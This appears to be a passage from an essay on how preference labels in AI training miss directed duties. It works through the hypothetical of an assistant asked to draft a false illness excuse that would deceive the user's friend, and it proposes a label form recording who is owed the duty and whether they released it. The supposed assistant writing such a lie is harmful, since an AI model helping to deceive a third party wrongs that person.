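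OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could help absent people indirectly, since a user's account of a quarrel may well contain such premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update, in October, that gave clearer guidance on human intent and personalisation, among other subjects.

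Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model to help both society and the people it works for, without doing anything unsafe, unethical or deceptive. The model has to balance its helpfulness among its "principals", who are Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the users. Daniel isn't a principal, though he can benefit from the rule against unethical or deceptive actions. Whether that rule forbids drafting Ana's excuse is a matter of interpretation, since Ana would be the one telling the lie.

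Rules like these could prevent many wrongs. A model that refuses to invent illnesses will protect Daniel even if its developer had only honesty in mind. But following a general rule against harm or deception doesn't by itself amount to treating him as someone Ana owes a visit. The assistant also has to recognise that Daniel, not Ana, can release her from that duty.

Daniel could become a user too by asking the same assistant how to answer Ana's message about her cold. He might give a thumbs-up if it drafted a kind reply wishing her a quick recovery, but Ana's rating would still be the only one on the excuse that deceived him.

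## Labels that name the person wronged

Neither Ana's thumbs-up for the excuse nor an annotator's bare "better" records that the excuse would wrong Daniel. Developers who want that recorded could ask annotators more specific questions, or ask different people. Whether either would work depends partly on what the developers think an annotator's judgment is for.

### What annotators are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can play. In the first, extension, annotators judge replies as the designers would if they had time to read them all. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

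Labels that name the person wronged can reflect a rule about directed duties if the designers already have one. For example, when the guidelines state that only the person who received a promise can cancel it, annotators who follow them will mark down the reply that tells Ana to call Daniel's parents, rather than Daniel, about her promise to him. But if the designers never thought about people like Daniel, the labels of an annotator who does will look like mistakes.

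In the second role, annotators provide evidence, so their judgments can give designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's beliefs, such as whether people find a word offensive. Whether Ana would wrong Daniel is more like a question of fact. If a survey found that 80% of people don't mind small lies between friends, the designers would learn about public opinion, but Daniel could still have a complaint.

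Annotators can therefore give evidence of a wronging if they know what Ana promised, to whom, and whether she has been released. More annotators can help. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge if the judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If five such annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But more annotators don't help if none of them has seen the text in which Daniel released Ana.

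In the third role, annotators have some authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority. A group might, if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. The group would then be a kind of "mini-legislature", and the designers would have reason to follow its decisions even when they disagreed with them.

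This is authority over the assistant, whereas Darwall's representative authority is the standing to hold Ana to account. Neither includes Daniel's individual authority. A well-chosen group could legitimately decide that the assistant shouldn't invent illnesses for anybody, but if the group voted that Ana didn't have to visit Daniel's parents, she would still have to ask him.

### Splitting the question

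Annotators often can't tell which role they have. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI's instruction to make sure replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could follow it by applying company policy, their own understanding of those words, or the standards of the wider community. Coyne thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

Coyne's main proposal is to split annotation into separate dimensions and to choose the annotators, instructions, checks and aggregation method to suit each one. Designers can largely decide whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, but they need a representative sample to find out what people consider offensive. Factual questions about a medicine should go to people who know the facts, and the question of whether the assistant should take a stance on a political controversy should go to a group with some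 democratic authority.

Ana's request can be divided in the same way, although Coyne doesn't discuss duties owed to a particular person. The tone of the message is a question of style. Whom she promised, and whether that person has released her, are questions for people who have the facts. Reasonable people disagree about whether an assistant should ever write white lies for its users, so a representative group might have a claim to settle the question.

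Separate pipelines take more computing power, as Coyne acknowledges, and somebody still has to decide what to do when the dimensions conflict. Coyne replies that using a single reward score already means weighing them against one another, but less openly. That is true, but weighing may be the wrong way to treat a directed duty. If the developer adds a score for charm to a score for how the message treats Daniel, a charming enough lie will outscore an honest reply. The developer could instead require every reply to treat Daniel acceptably and compare tone only among the replies that do.

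### Questions about duties and benefits

Researchers have been asking annotators about broken promises for some time. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the choices 28 language models made in 687 easy moral scenarios and 680 hard ones, all based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Annotators said whether each action caused harm or violated trust. For the easy scenarios, a "yes" led to ten more questions, while for the hard ones annotators answered all ten about every action. The questions included whether the action would intentionally deceive someone, break a promise, or violate the person's "obligations or duties".

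Three annotators answered each question. All three agreed 83% of the time on the easy scenarios and 70% on the hard ones. These figures are not corrected for chance, which could account for much of the agreement. If 90% of the answers were "no", three people answering at random in that proportion would all agree 73% of the time.

For Ana's excuse, an annotator would answer "yes" to the questions about deception and broken promises. The answers would be the same whether she had promised Daniel or his parents, because none of the ten questions asks who is owed the duty. The same gap affects one of the survey's own scenarios, in which a police officer catches a best friend stealing clothes from a big store and can either file a report or talk to the friend. An annotator who answers that keeping quiet violates a duty may think the officer owes it to the store, the police force or the public.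 The instructions for the hard scenarios told annotators to treat duties to animals as equal to duties to people, but the form had no space to say who was owed a duty.

In a more recent study, *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) did ask annotators about a particular person. They wanted to find out whether models treat people differently according to race and gender, so they needed to know which decisions were bad for the person concerned. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, and had three annotators record which of two options was better for the person described, ignoring whether it was right. The annotators also recorded which option they would choose themselves.

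The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators agreed closely on which option was better for the person (0.92) but much less on which option to choose (0.32 before they read about the consequences and 0.36 afterwards).

But the person who gains may not be the one who is wronged. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students in class. The person described is the bully, so although the annotators chose to report the bullying, they recorded that the teacher's silence would be better for the bully. The students, whom the bully is wronging, have no entry. A developer who used this benefit label to find out whom an action wrongs would identify the bully as the victim of the report.

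The study suggests that specific questions produce more consistent answers than "What should be done?". The question "To whom did Ana make the promise?" should also produce consistent answers, at least when her message contains the information. "Whom would she wrong?" is harder because it also requires a moral judgment, and the 0.92 doesn't show that people would agree on that judgment.

### Asking people like Daniel

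Another approach is to change who judges. Researchers who study abusive online comments have long faced the problem that the people a comment insults may be a small minority of the annotators. If developers take a majority vote, the labels can come from people who were never the target of such comments.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A developer or moderator then chooses the make-up of a "jury", such as six men and six women, divided equally among White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American and Pacific Islander jurors. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the results. The make-up can also depend on the comment, for example with more jurors who are religious when the comment is about religion.

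In the study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

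In jury learning, a person has to choose the jury, and might not recognise whom a comment insults. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates this step. One model predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate its offensiveness from 0 to 4. Together, they predicted the target group's ratings 22% better than a model given no information about individual annotators.

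Later work applied the idea to training language models. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to whichever groups the model currently serves worst. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a study by Bergman and colleagues that asked members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules AI should follow, and found that their rules differed from the developers'. But Li warns that participation puts the burden on these groups to work out and communicate their values, which is easier for communities that already have the means to organise.

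All this is an improvement for insults aimed at a group. Members of the group may understand the insult better than outsiders, and each may have a complaint of their own. A promise is different because Ana made hers to one person, Daniel, and she doesn't owe the visit to any group he belongs to.

The most relevant group might be people whose friends have let them down. A jury of twelve such people could tell a developer a good deal about what it is like to receive a false excuse, and whether they would rather have heard about the concert. Their answers would be useful evidence on Jonker's contractualist account, which depends on the interests of a role. But no juror can release Ana, or know from their own experience whether Daniel has.

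Predicting Daniel's own answer wouldn't be enough either. Even if a model given years of his messages predicted with 99% confidence that he would tell Ana to enjoy the concert, she would still need him to say so. Coyne classes jury learning under the authority model because developers choose jurors for who they are. Whatever authority real jurors might have over the design of a system, predicting what Daniel would say doesn't exercise Daniel's authority.

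Developers could get closer by recruiting pairs of friends who both agree to take part. One friend would ask the assistant for help with a message to the other, who would later learn the facts and say whether the message had wronged them. The rating would then come from the person who was owed the duty, but the process would be slow, and recipients might be too polite to complain, as people sometimes are when they receive an apology.

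### Standards instead of preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that developers shouldn't be aiming at preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet standards that are appropriate to its role and that the people concerned should negotiate and agree on. They point out that annotators usually judge how well a reply meets some standard, such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would like for themselves, and that their labels are evidence of what the standard requires.

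Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the ideal for a general-purpose assistant is a good assistant, one that would respect the values of both the person it helps and other people. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to do the harm itself.

This ideal gives Daniel some protection, but it doesn't distinguish him from his parents. Ana isn't angry with anyone, and Daniel and his parents all have preferences about Saturday that an assistant could respect. The standard would need a more specific rule, such as "don't treat a promise as cancelled unless the person who received it has cancelled it". Developers could give that rule to human annotators or to a model that judges replies. The rule would still be useless when the judge couldn't tell who had received the promise.

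One of the paper's examples comes closer to a directed duty. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might still have a veto, perhaps because mutual respect requires taking their claims seriously. One affected person's objection would then count for more than the enjoyment of many others. Each author can license only their own work, so a committee of novelists could help write the policy but couldn't give permission on behalf of a novelist who had refused. Daniel likewise needs more than a representative when the rules are written.

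In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) proposes a standard that does specify who is owed the duties. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, much as professionals in positions of trust owe these to their clients. The developer can breach such a duty without harming the user, just as Ana can wrong Daniel with a lie he never discovers. But these duties are owed to Ana, as the user, not to Daniel. They might even seem to favour writing whatever she asks for, although a lawyer's loyalty to a client doesn't normally extend to lying to others on the client's behalf.

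*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel, 2025), an account of alignment that Iason Gabriel developed with Geoff Keeling, gives people in Daniel's position a more obvious place. Gabriel and Keeling argue that two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also think these goals don't take seriously the need to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Since the excuse would affect Daniel, the principles behind it would have to be justifiable to him as well as to Ana.

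But a fair process produces general principles, which someone still has to apply to the Saturday case. The word "claim" can also mislead here. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. That is a sensible way to divide something among people who all have claims to it, but if Daniel releases Ana, he no longer has a claim to weigh. Anyone weighing claims therefore first needs to know who has one and whether that person has waived it.

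Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would put less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI accountable to those it affects. They compare AI systems with public health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions that most people accept. In their view, people accept these decisions because elected bodies indirectly oversee them and because those who make them can give reasons that others can challenge. No label could let Daniel challenge the excuse, since annotators would have finished their work long before he received it. But a way to complain wouldn't help him much either if he believed Ana was ill.

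### A label for Ana's case

A more informative label could still make him less likely to receive the excuse. Li discusses the philosophical distinction between thin concepts, such as "good" and "bad", and thick ones, such as "cruel" and "honest", which describe something as well as evaluating it. "Better" is a very thin concept. A thicker label would also record what Ana owes and to whom.

The table gives one possible label for the excuse about a cold. Its design is inferred from the accounts of directed duties, and its four fields cover what those accounts treat as important.

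| Field | Entry | What a third party could fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Visit Daniel's parents on Saturday, as promised | The whole entry, because Ana's message mentions the promise |
| Person owed | Daniel | The whole entry, because the message names him as the recipient |
| Known release | None in the conversation | Whether the conversation contains a release, but not whether Daniel has given one elsewhere |
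| Remedy due | The truth and an apology to Daniel, if Ana sends the excuse and doesn't visit | What she would owe him, but not whether he accepts it or forgives her |

An annotator who read only Ana's message could complete this label in a minute or two. The first two fields need an "unclear" option for when the message doesn't show who received the promise. Some cases need more than one row. For example, the excuse would also breach Ana's duty not to deceive Daniel, and if his parents were expecting her for lunch, she might have a separate duty to them.

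The release field needs the most careful wording. Annotators can check "None in the conversation" against the text, but "Not released" would be a claim about Daniel that they usually can't check. If they could write only "yes" or "no", many would write "no" when they didn't know.

Of all the fields, the remedy field depends most on the reply. If Ana follows the suggestion to ask Daniel and respects his answer, she owes no apology. If she rings his parents instead and stays away because they don't mind, she owes Daniel an apology, even though she has been honest with everyone. An annotator who ranked this reply highly for being considerate might notice the problem when they reached the remedy field.

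Forgiveness is up to Daniel, so the form should not have a "forgiven" box, except perhaps to record that the conversation includes a message from him forgiving her.

Developers could use the completed labels to train a separate model to recognise replies that treat a promise as cancelled when nobody has cancelled it. They could then exclude those replies before comparing the rest for tone. They could also set aside comparisons in which the person owed is "unclear", or use them to teach the assistant to ask. But to avoid the problem of hidden context, they would have to make sure the assistant had the same information as the annotators.

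Using this form doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute about directed duties. Theorists might disagree about an infant or an animal, for whom the release field would have to be marked "not applicable", but few people ask an assistant how to get out of a promise to either.

### Cost, disagreement and privacy

The obvious objection to these labels is their cost. Scherrer and colleagues paid about 100 annotators $15 an hour, for a total of $4,600, or roughly $3.40 for each scenario in the final survey. At that rate, adding similar questions to all 40,476 comparisons in NVIDIA's dataset would cost about $136,000, which is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company that trains leading models. Most of those comparisons presumably don't involve a promise, an apology or a quarrel, so developers could use a cheap model to find the ones that do. A model could also draft the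 entries for people to check. The extra detail may justify part of the cost, since Coyne cites evidence that judgments about separate aspects of a reply work better in training than overall judgments.

Annotators will also disagree about the new fields, as they already do about which reply is "better". Buyl and colleagues found that annotators of two publicly available safety datasets frequently used their discretion arbitrarily. Separate fields at least make it easier to see what annotators disagree about. If two annotators both enter "Daniel" as the person owed but rank the replies differently, they may be disagreeing about tone or about how serious a white lie is. If one enters "Daniel" and the other "his parents", either the message is unclear or one of them has misread it.

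How developers should respond to low agreement between annotators depends on the label field. Coyne considers agreement a suitable check when annotators give evidence about a fact, but not when they exercise authority or represent the range of opinion in a community. Low agreement about who received the promise is therefore a warning sign. Low agreement about whether Ana owes Daniel a full confession or just an apology may reflect a real moral disagreement, and averaging the answers would hide it.

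Giving annotators worked examples and removing those whose labels differ would produce agreement. This is mostly harmless when the question is who received a promise, but when the question is what remedy is owed, annotators would again be reporting the designers' judgments instead of their own. If the designers believed that nobody needs to apologise for a white lie, their annotators would soon agree with them, and the company's labels would be consistent but would all leave out Daniel's complaint.

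Privacy is a harder problem, because the label records information about someone who never agreed to take part. Developers can replace Daniel's name with "the friend who received the promise", since the label only has to record his relation to Ana. Work by Fleisig and colleagues in a different setting is somewhat encouraging. They wanted to predict annotators' ratings without asking intrusive questions about matters such as sexual orientation. Questions about people's experiences and opinions of online content improved the predictions as much as demographic details did, though using both worked best.

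But removing Daniel's name doesn't help with the release field. The best evidence of a release is often in private messages between Ana and Daniel, and he may not want a company to read them to label her request more accurately. In most cases, annotators should probably accept "none in the conversation" and not look for more evidence. The company could ask Daniel himself, but he would then learn from a stranger that Ana had been thinking of lying to him.
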